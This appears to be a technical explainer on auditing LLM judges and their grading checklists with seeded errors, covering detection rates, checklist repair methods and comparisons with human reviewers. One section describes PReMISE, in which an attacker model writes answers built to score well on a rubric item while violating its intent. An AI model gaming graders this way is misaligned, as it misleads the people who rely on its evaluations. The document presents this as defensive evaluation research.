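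Omissions and ordering errors were especially hard to catch. With the rubric, GPT-4-Turbo missed 68 of the 69 answers that lacked a critical fact and all 71 that had events or steps in the wrong order, but it caught 102 of 149 calculation errors.

### Newer judges on seeded errors

Judges from 2025 notice far more, at least in mathematics. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, started from 450 worked solutions in which human annotators had marked every step correct. An LLM replaced one step near the middle of each with a plausible version that did not follow from the step before. In one test, the judge read the solution as far as the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In another, it read the whole solution and had to say where the error was, if there was one. Mittal and Arike ran both tests on the unaltered solutions as well:

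| Judge | One step: detected | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: detected | Whole solution: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

On single steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 has the highest detection rate but ranks last once false alarms are subtracted. It scores 65 points, compared with 71 for GPT-4.1 and 82 for o4-mini. On whole solutions, detection rates stay high, but false alarm rates rise to between 40% and 55%. A typical solution has 13 steps, and each one is another chance for the judge to flag something correct.

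Some detections on whole solutions were also lucky. The best judge, o4-mini, reported an error in 94% of the altered solutions but pointed to the right step in only 68%. An auditor who records only whether the score dropped would credit the judge with all 94%. Auditors can get a more accurate count by asking the judge where the error is and comparing its answer with the record of the seeded error.

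Missing steps were again harder to notice than wrong ones. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, and the judges still gave average completeness scores of around 3 out of 4. Because the deletions were random, some of the missing steps may have been unimportant.

### Newer judges on real outputs

Another way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts on ordinary outputs with human verdicts, one checklist item at a time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* does this for 2,458 pairs, each consisting of an output and a checklist item. Two groups of annotators labelled every pair, agreed on 90.4% of them, and rechecked the evidence for the rest. About two-thirds of the pairs involve research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the others involve full records of a coding agent's work, which average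 49,400.

The study measures balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the satisfied items that the judge accepts and the unsatisfied items that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results for four of the 18 judges:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 88.1% | 71.6% |
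| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges score close to the human annotators, whose scores are slightly inflated because their labels helped decide the final ones. The small model does almost as well as the large ones on reports but falls far behind on coding records, where the evidence for one item may be spread across dozens of commands, edits and repairs. A team that chooses a cheap judge based on its performance on short outputs could therefore find that it grades agents poorly. All of these models now have successors.

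The judges mainly erred by accepting items that the output only partly satisfied or by inventing requirements that the items did not contain. A judge's strictness varied with the material. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding records, often treating optional conditions as compulsory, but lenient with research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning. So an audit on one kind of task is weak evidence of how strict the same judge will be on another. The study also excluded about 6% of the original items because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and a team's own checklist may well contain such items.

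Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores in *RUBRICEVAL*, which includes only cases that judges disputed. They used ordinary model responses to instructions, with no seeded errors. Four LLM judges assessed each response against its whole checklist, and Pan and colleagues discarded every item on which all four agreed. The judges then assessed the remaining items one at a time, and the 2,034 on which they now agreed form the easy set. The rest went to two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and the 1,452 on which these two agreed form the hard set.

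GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easy set but 56.0% on the hard set, barely better than guessing. Also on the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. The highest score was o3's 84.8%, but o3 had helped decide the labels.

GPT-4o's score of 56% can't be read as its accuracy on all checklist items, because both sets leave out the items that judges find easy. Some of the labels are probably wrong as well. Two people checked a sample of 160 and disagreed with 15% of them, so even a judge that always agreed with people would score well below 100%. The hard set is useful for comparing judges on borderline cases, but not for estimating how often they miss errors in ordinary work.

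### Interference between criteria

A judge can grade all the items on a checklist in one call or use a separate call for each. One call is cheaper, but the verdict on each item then depends partly on the other items. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures this effect by comparing a judge's verdict on an item alone with its verdict on the same item in a list.

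On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with up to ten items each in this test, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of the items, but every verdict stayed the same in only 36% of the conversations. These figures are compatible because ten independent verdicts, each with an 88.7% chance of staying the same, would all do so only 30% of the time. When the judges repeated the same evaluation, they gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time, so random variation does not explain the changes, and reordering the list could by itself change a verdict.

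All the judges in that study were open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may be more consistent. Training a model to imitate its own single-item verdicts raised Qwen3-8B's agreement between the two formats from 82% to 87% on the same medical conversations, but didn't help Qwen3-32B there. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake in both formats.

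Other evidence suggests that the single-item verdicts are usually better. In a comparison by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% with one item per call and 70.4% with the whole checklist. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. This comparison somewhat favours separate calls, because LLMs judging one item at a time supplied the labels for the easy set. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, where people supplied the labels, the effect depended on the material. Putting four or five items in one call lowered every tested judge's score on coding records, often by more than ten points, but made little consistent difference on research reports.

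An audit should group checklist items exactly as the suite does in normal use. If the suite sends the judge ten items at once, an auditor who tests them one by one will probably overestimate the detection rate. Adding an item can also change the verdicts on the old ones, so after each addition it is worth rerunning all the seeded errors and harmless edits, not just the errors the new item is meant to catch.

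### What improves detection, and what it costs

#### Separate calls and explicit reasoning

The simplest improvement to try is judging each checklist item in a separate call. A ten-item checklist then takes ten calls, each including the whole output. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the cost rises by much less than the number of calls. Asking for a rationale before the verdict also helps, though it makes the response longer. In a comparison by Pan and colleagues, it added 6.7 points to GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy.

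Telling the judge what kind of error to look for may help too. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) plants 80 small changes in how certain, frequent or precise a statement is, such as changing "may" to "must", and compares judges with and without a checklist that includes negations and qualifications. In an earlier round with 40 topics, this checklist reduced wrongful approvals more than the alternatives did. The experiment also has two easy controls that other audits could copy, since a judge that fails them is not ready for a test with subtle errors. A comparison counts as complete only if the judge accepts at least 90% of the copies in which just the heading changed and at most 5% of the copies that flatly deny the source.

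#### Checking one claim at a time

Another approach splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, tested it on 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers mostly from Wikipedia. They made five versions of each answer, one a faithful paraphrase and the other four with progressively more factual errors. In an answer about American independence, the mildest corruption moves the adoption of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5. The most severe also changes the year and replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

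A good metric should give lower scores as the errors accumulate, so its correlation with the level of corruption should be close to −1:

| Method | Correlation with level of corruption | Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B splits the claims, a small model checks them | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| RAGAS, a claim-checking tool, with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

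The other five judges in the study, all small open-weight models, did no better than Llama 3.3 70B on either measure. The claim checker is clearly ahead in the fairest comparison, which uses the same model in both roles. Some of its advantage may come from always comparing the claims with the correct answer.

These correlations are weak evidence that a metric catches near-miss errors, though. A metric can do well by distinguishing an answer with one wrong date from one with mostly wrong facts, and still be unreliable at detecting the single wrong date. Some of the staged edits were also not subtle. The mildest version of the independence answer still says that Congress had voted "two days earlier, on July 2", which contradicts the August 5 date it gives.

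*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests single errors more directly. It uses 380 pairs of medical answers to which a judge with a checklist had given equal scores. Each pair consists of an original and a copy with one seeded error. A tool split the answers into claims, searched for evidence on each claim and checked whether the evidence supported it. The tool picked out the seeded error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the checklist scores had missed.

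The tool also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the originals. These were unverified answers from OpenAI's o3, so the flags may be false alarms or may point to real mistakes. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows that counting such flags as false alarms can be misleading. Its judges flagged some answers that had avoided a planted false claim, and people reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22 cases, the judge had found a different, real error. Two others came from labelling mistakes, one was unclear, and none was a confirmed false alarm. Before trusting a false alarm rate, an auditor should have someone read a sample of the flagged originals.

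Checking claims also takes many searches and model calls for each answer, and Farrow and colleagues did not try a version with a better medical source because of the cost. The method cannot find an omitted warning, because there is no claim to look up, so they left omissions out of this test, although omissions are among the errors that ordinary judges miss most.

#### Adding more judges

A second judge helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 5,003 human-rated pairs of an output and a criterion. They compared LLM judges with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

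The decision models and the LLM judges work differently but made many of the same mistakes. When Jev, one of the decision models, was confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if their mistakes had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge saved money, but because of these shared mistakes, it was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge.

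In the study of agentic tasks, the three leading judges shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding records. That is also more than chance would produce, if the study measures overlap as the items both judges get wrong divided by the items at least one gets wrong. By that measure, two independent judges that are each wrong about 10% of the time would have an overlap of about 5%, because both would be wrong on 1% of items and at least one on 19%. A second judge could still catch many of the first judge's mistakes. The human ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch used are also more subjective, and some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the judges consistently read a scale differently from the human raters.

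An auditor can test whether a second judge helps by running both judges on the same seeded errors. Suppose each catches 70 of 100. If they miss the same 30, the second judge adds nothing, but if their misses are independent, both will miss only about 9. The second judge can also add false alarms, so the auditor has to run both on the harmless edits too.

### How human reviewers compare

Human graders also miss planted errors. Medical journals tested this on peer reviewers long before anyone used LLM judges. Godlee and colleagues (1998) planted errors in a manuscript and divided the reviewers into groups. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that some reviewers knew who had written the manuscript, others did not, and some had to sign their reports.

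Schroter and colleagues (2008) added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of medical trials. More than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ* took part, and between 418 and 522 of them assessed each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, or about 30%. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several experiments of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

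Detection rates above 80% do not mean that LLM judges are better than expert reviewers. A reviewer has to search a whole paper without knowing what to look for, and may stop after finding enough to recommend rejection. The judges in Mittal and Arike's easier test only had to say whether one step followed from the one before. *FLAWS* gives language models a task closer to the reviewers' by asking them to identify the passage in a paper that contains the error.

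People do much better with narrower questions. Annotators in the study of agentic tasks checked one item at a time and had a balanced accuracy of over 90%. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) describes a test on 119 real trial reports with no planted errors. Researchers who had never reviewed a trial used an online tool that took them through nine aspects of the reporting. They classified an average of 6.39 aspects correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviews. They also completed a training module, which may explain part of the difference. However, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found that training alone had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports across four trials with 616 reviewers, although the results varied widely.

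A team that uses human ratings to validate an LLM judge should also audit the raters. It can slip a few seeded errors and harmless edits into their normal work, and ask them about specific requirements instead of asking for an overall mark. If the raters miss most of the errors, the judge's agreement with them is not evidence that it can catch errors.

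## Finding and repairing gaps in checklists

A judge with a checklist may give full or nearly full marks to an answer with a seeded error for three reasons: no item covers the error, the judge misapplies an item that does, or the lost marks barely change the total. The right repair depends on the reason, so it is worth identifying the reason first. Adding an item won't help if the judge misapplies an existing one, nor will rewording an item worth only 3 marks out of 100.

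### Why a seeded error survived

Suppose a judge passes a lease summary that says "You get the deposit back when you leave the flat." The seeded error is a dropped condition: the landlord returns the deposit only if the flat is undamaged.

The auditor can start with the item scores, which take no extra grading. If the altered summary lost marks on a relevant item, the judge noticed the error and the total hid it. When an item has weight *w* in a list with total weight *W*, an answer that loses a share *s* of the item's marks loses this many points out of 100:

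100 × *s* × *w* ÷ *W*

In a checklist with a total weight of 17, completely failing an item of weight 1 lowers the score from 100 to 94, which is still a pass in most suites. Evaluators can fix this by giving the item more weight or making it compulsory, so that any answer that fails the item fails overall.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a related flaw in weighted totals, which score each checklist item independently even when one item matters only if the answer satisfies another. A summary that gives the wrong notice period can still earn points for clearly explaining how to give notice.

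If the altered summary lost no marks on any item, a contracts expert should grade it with the same checklist. If the expert marks an item as unmet and the judge marked it as met, the judge misapplied that item. Wording the item more clearly or grading it in a separate call may be enough to fix this.

If the expert also finds every item satisfied, the list has no item for the error. To confirm this, the auditor can add an explicit one, such as "Says that the landlord returns the deposit only if the flat is undamaged", and have the judge grade both versions again. If only the altered summary loses marks, the judge can catch the error when an item covers it. If the altered summary still passes, the judge lacks the ability or the information to catch the error, and more items are unlikely to help.

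The explicit item is only for diagnosis, since it would be useless for a lease with different terms. A permanent item should state the general requirement, such as "Keeps every condition attached to a payment or a right".

Small judges can misapply items very often. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took items from HealthBench and had a model write two answers for each, one meant to satisfy the item and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old judge, correctly reversed its verdict between the two answers in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Another small model wrote the answers, so some may not have satisfied or violated the item as intended.

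Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and reversed the checklist item. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. This is weaker evidence, because the correct verdict doesn't always change. For example, an answer that never mentions aspirin satisfies neither "recommends aspirin" nor "advises against aspirin".

These rates are weak evidence about larger judges, but the paired answers are an easy way to test any item. If a judge cannot tell an answer that clearly meets the item from one that clearly doesn't, it will not catch a near-miss error either.

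### A table of errors against items

When many errors survive, it helps to set out which items responded to which errors. In this invented example, each class has ten seeded errors, and each number shows how many of them cost the summary marks on that item:

| | Figures match the contract | Duties fall on the right party | Every clause is in the contract | Clear and well organised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
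| Wrong value | 9 | – | – | – |
| Swapped party | – | 8 | – | – |
| Invented clause | – | 1 | 7 | – |
| Dropped condition | – | – | – | – |
| Harmless edit (10) | – | – | 3 | – |

The row for dropped conditions is empty, so no item caught any of those ten errors. None of the four items mentions conditions, which suggests that the list needs a new item that covers them.

The bottom row shows a different problem. The item about invented clauses penalised three of the ten harmless edits, perhaps because the judge mistook a reworded clause for a new one. The clarity item's column is empty, but that is no reason to delete the item, since none of these errors made a summary unclear.

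### AgentEval's deletion test

An early automatic check on checklist items removed sentences at random. *Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications* (Arabzadeh, Huo and colleagues, 2024) describes AgentEval, a tool in which GPT-4 proposes criteria for an application and then scores outputs against them. For competition mathematics problems, the criteria included clarity, efficiency and completeness.

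Arabzadeh and colleagues tested the criteria by deleting 25% of the sentences from solutions by three systems and having GPT-4 score both versions. The damaged solutions scored lower on clarity and completeness, and on most of a longer list of criteria. AgentEval can revise its criteria using this test and a check on how much the scores vary when GPT-4 grades the same solution repeatedly.

A solution missing a quarter of its sentences is easy to recognise as damaged, so a criterion can pass this test and still miss a single wrong step. A sound criterion can also fail the test, because random deletion may remove only unimportant sentences.

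### How Mubric repairs a checklist

Mubric, the method of Yang and colleagues, seeds more realistic errors and uses the survivors to rewrite the checklist. Using its 201 operators mined from rejected answers, it goes through these steps for each new task:

1. The judge model drafts a checklist from the task description, and another model writes a reference answer.
2. A model selects operators that suit the task and applies each one separately to the reference answer.
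3. A verifier keeps a mutant only if it contains the intended error and is worse than the reference answer.
4. The judge scores the reference answer and every mutant on each item separately, from 0 to 4. The weighted item scores give a total out of 100.
5. A mutant counts as detected if its total is at least 8 points lower than the reference answer's, or its score on any item is at least 2 points lower.
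6. A model reads the undetected errors and rewords an item, changes its weight or adds a new one.
7. The judge grades the same mutants with the new list. Mubric keeps the new list only if it penalises the errors more than the old one did.

Under step 5, an answer that completely fails the weight-1 item in the earlier example counts as detected, even though it loses only 6 points overall.

Before step 6, the judge regrades each apparent miss three times, and the majority decides. This keeps one noisy score from prompting a rewrite, but regrading only the misses would inflate any detection rate reported from these grades.

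#### The tahini recipe

In one example, a user asks how to make tahini. The reference answer says to toast the sesame seeds lightly, because burnt seeds can taste bitter. The mutant says instead that toasting removes all the seeds' natural oils and that this helps prevent bitterness. The claim is false, but the ingredients and steps are unchanged.

The initial checklist had seven items, on matters such as using sesame seeds, grinding them to a paste and giving the steps in a sensible order. None required the explanations to be true, and both answers scored 100.

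Mubric added a checklist item of weight 2 against false or misleading claims about tahini's ingredients, preparation or properties. With the new checklist, the reference answer still scored 100, while the mutant fell to 87.50 and got 1 out of 4 on the new item.

The new item accounted for only part of the drop. The mutant also lost a point on an item about ingredient quantities, which Mubric had revised in response to other errors. Its quantities matched the reference answer's, so the lost point was probably noise or a side effect of the false claim. The 3-point drop on the new item was enough by itself for the mutant to count as detected.

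#### Items that were there all along

In the other two published examples, the initial checklist already had a relevant item, but the judge misapplied it. In one, the estimate of how many words people speak each day, the mutant gives 130 × 60 as 78,000. An item ruled out major calculation errors, yet the judge gave the mutant full marks on it, then did the same in all three regradings. The reworded item requires every intermediate step to be correct and the final estimate to follow from those steps. With this wording, the mutant scored 0 out of 4 on the item and 82.35 overall.

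The other is the web program that shows the empty form again instead of the results. The original item required a response that "correctly passes the two inputs to a result page", and the mutant got full marks. The new wording forbids the program from sending the user back to the form. The mutant then scored 2 out of 4 on the item and 88.46 overall.

Three chosen examples can't show how common each cause is, but they do show that a survivor doesn't always call for a new item.

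### How much the repairs helped

Yang and colleagues tested the finished checklists on 703 tasks from two benchmarks, 574 from *RubricBench* (2026) and 129 from RM-Bench. Each task had a preferred and a rejected answer, and a checklist was right if the judge gave the preferred answer the higher score. With results for two judges combined, Mubric's accuracy was 57.27%. The best of six rival methods, which merges criteria from several simulated evaluators, reached 49.78%.

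The results for each dataset imply that about 60% of that lead came from the 129 RM-Bench conversations, which made up 18% of the tasks. On the *RubricBench* tasks alone, Mubric led by about 3.6 points.

#### Ties

Oddly, all six rivals scored below the 50% that guessing would give, and one scored only 33.84%. Ties may be one reason. Yang and colleagues predict that people prefer the answer with the higher score, but they give no rule for equal scores. If a tie counts as a wrong prediction, a checklist can score below 50% without favouring bad answers.

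Suppose a checklist scores the preferred answer higher in 34 of 100 pairs, the rejected answer higher in 26, and both the same in 40. Its accuracy is 34% if ties count as wrong and 54% if each tie earns half a point. Ties are especially likely with short lists of yes/no items, which the lowest-scoring method uses.

The checklists may also have scored the wrong answer higher, because both benchmarks include rejected answers that look better than they are. The share of ties would show how much each explanation matters. If ties were common, part of Mubric's lead would come from separating answers that other checklists scored equally, which is useful but different from correcting a wrong choice.

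#### What the seeded errors contributed

Yang and colleagues' comparison of mined and invented operators, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge, also included a list that a model revised without seeing any seeded errors:

| Checklist | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial list | 47.94% |
| Revised by a model that saw no seeded errors | 45.38% |
| Revised with operators invented for each task | 44.24% |
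| Full Mubric | 51.78% |

Asking a capable model to improve the list without evidence made it slightly worse, so the seeded errors seem to have mattered.

The revised list gains 3.84 points over the initial list, or 27 tasks out of 703. Yang and colleagues report significance tests only for Mubric against competing methods, not for this gain. If the revision changed the result on 30% of the tasks, a net gain of 27 would be just under two standard errors, so chance could explain it.

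With the same judge, the best rival's accuracy was about 45%. Mubric's accuracy was roughly 6.4 points higher, and its initial list already had about 2.5 points of that lead before Mubric seeded any errors.

The choice of detection thresholds had little effect. Yang and colleagues tried seven combinations on the RM-Bench conversations, and six gave the same accuracy. The seventh, which used the strictest threshold for a single item, got one fewer task right.

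### Attacking one item at a time

Mubric's errors imitate mistakes models have already made. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests checklists against an opponent trying to fool the judge. Its checklists are meant for reuse across many tasks, so one weak item can affect a whole benchmark.

An attacker model reads a checklist item and writes 500 answers designed to score well on it while violating its intent. If the item asks for claims that rest on evidence, the attacker might fill an answer with citations that don't support its claims. The judge then scores each answer on the item from 0 to 10. A different model, the verifier, decides whether each answer that scores 7 or more is an exploit or genuinely good, without seeing the judge's score or the attacker's strategy. The fool rate is the number of exploits the verifier confirms divided by the total number of answers the attacker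 wrote.

When an item has weaknesses, a model proposes repairs from a fixed set of seven kinds of edit. These are four of them, with examples adapted from the paper:

| Edit | Original item | Added or changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the score | "Score factual accuracy from 1 to 5" | "No more than 2 if any checkable claim is false" |
| Make a core requirement compulsory | "Average the scores for each part" | "No more than 2 overall unless correctness scores at least 3" |
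| Describe something observable | "Shows good reasoning" | "States its assumptions and derives each step from them" |
| Exclude empty signals | "Is well organised" | "No credit for headings that add nothing" |

The first two edits keep a total or an average from hiding a serious error. The other two make it harder for the judge to misapply the item.

Another edit, which needs more care, limits an item to the tasks it suits. In the example in *PReMISE*, an item about code scores 0 if the user didn't ask for code. If the checklist adds up its item scores, that would penalise good answers to questions that don't ask for code. Leaving the item out of the total for those questions would avoid this.

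Repaired items can be at most 150 words long. Roy and colleagues accept a repair only if it lowers the fool rate on examples they did not use to write it and does not reduce the judges' reliability by more than a set amount. This test is stricter than Mubric's, which reuses the errors that prompted the revision.

The repairs cut the average fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the limit on lost reliability, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and α to 0.488.

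These rates don't measure how often the judge would miss ordinary errors, because the attacker reads each item before writing, which made a large difference when models wrote bugs for unit tests. The verifier also makes mistakes. In a check on 42 answers, it labelled 22 as exploits, but a majority of three human annotators agreed on only 16 of those.

The repairs did not help judges choose the answer that people preferred. Their accuracy was 65.0% before the repairs and 64.9% after. A checklist can become harder to fool without agreeing better with human preferences on ordinary answers.

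#### Why agreement did not mean resistance

Roy and colleagues measured agreement and the fool rate for checklists from six methods:

| Source of the checklist | Agreement between judges (α) | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

Judges agreed least when using the Auto-Rubric lists, which were the hardest to exploit. The Inverse CAI lists had the second-highest agreement and the highest fool rate.

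Judges can agree because they all respond to the same superficial signs. If an item asks for a helpful, factual answer, several judges may give high marks to a polished answer that invents a refund policy. Roy and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary answers, where polish and quality often go together. The attacker deliberately writes polished but poor answers, so all the judges may make the same mistake.

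A poor checklist can also have a low fool rate. On one dataset, the Auto-Rubric items applied to only 3% of the prompts, so the attacker had few chances to violate them. AgentEval's lists had only four broad items, and an item as vague as "helpful" is hard to clearly violate. Roy and colleagues found that precise items gave the attacker a clearer target, so making a vague item more precise can raise its fool rate even if it makes the item more useful.

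### When a generated checklist is worse than none

Auditors often begin with a checklist that a model wrote, and such a list can make the judge less accurate before anyone repairs it. The survey's example of GPT-4o losing accuracy on JudgeBench comes from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They also tested GPT-4o on a large set of human preferences between chatbot answers:

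| GPT-4o's checklist | JudgeBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined by Shen and colleagues | 73.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy was about 12 points lower on both benchmarks with a checklist written from the task alone than with no checklist. Ties may explain part of the drop, because the method picks an answer only if its total is strictly higher. Showing the checklist writer eight sample answers raised accuracy on JudgeBench above the no-checklist baseline, but accuracy on human preferences remained below it.

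*PReMISE* reports smaller losses with newer judges. When judges read the whole checklist and gave a single verdict, the unrepaired checklists lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 67.8% to 65.2% and Kimi K2.5's from 70.3% to 67.9%. Keeping only the items that tended to favour the human-preferred answer raised accuracy to 68.6% and 70.5%, about the same as with no checklist. Any comparison of repairs should therefore include a judge without a checklist.

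*RubricBench* gives one reason for the harm. Generated lists covered at most 53.8% of the criteria that people wrote for the same tasks. In one example, the human checklist required a good answer to admit that part of the request wasn't feasible, while the generated list checked for things like specific software libraries. The judge using the generated list accepted an answer that misleadingly claimed to be complete and rejected an honest one with working code. Adding more technical items to that list would make the problem worse.

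The survey cites a comparison on 1,147 difficult pairs in which replacing generated checklists with human ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average. It also notes that generated criteria tend to be consistent within a model but differ between models. A team should therefore repeat the audit when it changes the model that writes its checklists.

### Repairs that backfire

It is always possible to reach a high detection rate on a fixed set of errors by adding an item for each one. In this invented example, a company repairs its checklist in two ways. List A gains 25 narrow items, such as "Gives the notice period as 30 days", while list B gains two general ones:

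| | Original list | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors used for the repair | 30 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| New errors from the same classes | 30 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Errors from classes held out of the repair | 20 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Harmless edits penalised | 6 of 60 | 16 of 60 | 7 of 60 |

List A looks better on the errors that prompted the repair, but most of its gain disappears on new errors of the same kinds because its author fitted it to the original examples. List B catches fewer of the original errors, but it catches new ones at almost the same rate, and the number of harmless edits it penalises hardly rises.

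The new errors should come from different source answers. If the auditor seeds the old and new errors in the same lease, a checklist item that mentions that lease's 30-day notice period may seem to generalise when it doesn't.

Holding out whole classes of errors tests whether the longer checklist has made the judge worse at catching errors it used to catch. A new item about dropped conditions need not help the judge catch swapped parties, so an unchanged detection rate for swapped parties is no cause for concern, but a fall is. The auditor has to choose the held-out errors before starting the repair and use them sparingly, because repeated revisions based on them would fit the checklist to those errors too.

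#### Longer lists

Besides changing the judge's verdicts on existing items, adding an item to a checklist reduces their weight in the total score. An answer that fails one of five equally weighted items scores 80%, but an answer that fails one of 20 scores 95%. If the pass mark is 90%, an answer that failed on the shorter checklist because of a single error will pass on the longer one, even though the judge still detects the error.

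Shen and colleagues' method splits any checklist item that more than two of the eight sample answers satisfy, discards new items that repeat old ones, and stops after 15 rejected proposals. The checklists grew from 7.4 items on average to about 20, so an equally weighted item's share of the total would fall from about 14% to 5%. When the method ran until 20 rejections instead, accuracy on JudgeBench with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%. The drop is only about 13 of the 350 pairs, so chance may have played a part. With weights that stop overlapping items from counting twice, accuracy hardly changed (73.3% and 73.1%), which suggests that overlap was part of the problem.

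Their other filter discards any item that favours answers by a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers by GPT-4o. This removes many items that reward the wrong thing, but it could also remove an item that catches a mistake GPT-4o makes and the weaker model doesn't. Someone looking for near-miss errors should read the discarded items before leaving them out.

After adding an item, an auditor can try removing or merging old ones and rerun the checklist on all the seeded errors and harmless edits. If the results stay the same, the shorter list is preferable, unless an old item covers a kind of error that nobody seeded.

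#### Items that penalise good answers

The reworded arithmetic item in the word-count example allows small differences, so it accepts the reference answer, which rounds 46.8 trillion to 47 trillion. An item requiring exact figures would also have caught the mutant, but it would have penalised the reference answer too.

Mubric's final check compares the mutants with one reference answer and includes no harmless edits, so it could accept a checklist item that suits that answer but penalises other good answers. An auditor should include paraphrases of the reference and several correct answers to the same task, written in different ways.

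#### Trying the new list on fresh outputs

Harmless edits come from a small set of originals, so they don't cover all the ways real outputs vary. Before adopting a repaired checklist, the auditor should apply both the old and new versions to recent outputs not used in the repair. An expert can then read only the outputs that received different verdicts, without knowing which version produced which verdict.

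Suppose the old and new checklists disagree on 45 of 500 outputs. The new one fails 40 that the old one passed, and passes 5 that the old one failed. If 28 of the 40 contain real errors and the 5 are all good, the new checklist catches 28 more errors, adds 12 false alarms, and removes 5. If only 8 of the 40 contain errors, the repair has mostly made the judge stricter, since the other 32 are good outputs that used to pass.

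Reading 45 outputs is enough to compare the two lists, but it can't reveal errors that both lists miss. To look for those, the expert also needs to read a random sample of the outputs that both lists passed. The expert can then base the next set of seeded errors on any errors found there.

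## Whether seeded errors stand in for real ones

An auditor would like to conclude that a suite which catches more seeded errors will also catch more real ones. That could mean any of these:

- Same errors: whatever catches a particular seeded error also catches real errors like it.
- Same ranking: if one suite catches more seeded errors than another, it catches more real ones too.
- Same rate: a suite that catches 65% of the seeded errors catches about 65% of the real ones.

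Seeded errors can resemble real ones, rank judges in the same order, or be caught at the same rate, and one of these can hold without the others. If one judge catches 80% of seeded errors and 50% of real ones, and another catches 60% and 30%, the ranking is right but both seeded rates are 30 points too high. Repairing a checklist depends on the errors being alike, choosing between two judges depends on the ranking, and correcting a pass rate depends on the catch rate.

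### Mutants and real software faults

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared how often test suites detect mutants and real faults in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* They used Space, a program of about 6,000 lines from the European Space Agency, with 38 faults found during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each from a large pool, then ran them on the real faults and a sample of mutants. The average suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

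They did the same with seven much smaller programs in which other researchers had tried to seed realistic faults by hand. The suites detected 90% to 99% of the mutants in these programs, but their detection rates for the hand-seeded faults were 6 to 34 percentage points lower. Judging the suites by the hand-seeded faults would probably have meant underrating them.

The hand-seeded faults were hard to detect partly because their makers had discarded every fault that 350 or more of their tests detected, about 38% of the original set. An auditor who drops errors because the grader catches them too easily will also be left with a harder set. No program in the study had both real and hand-seeded faults, so some of the difference in difficulty may also come from the programs.

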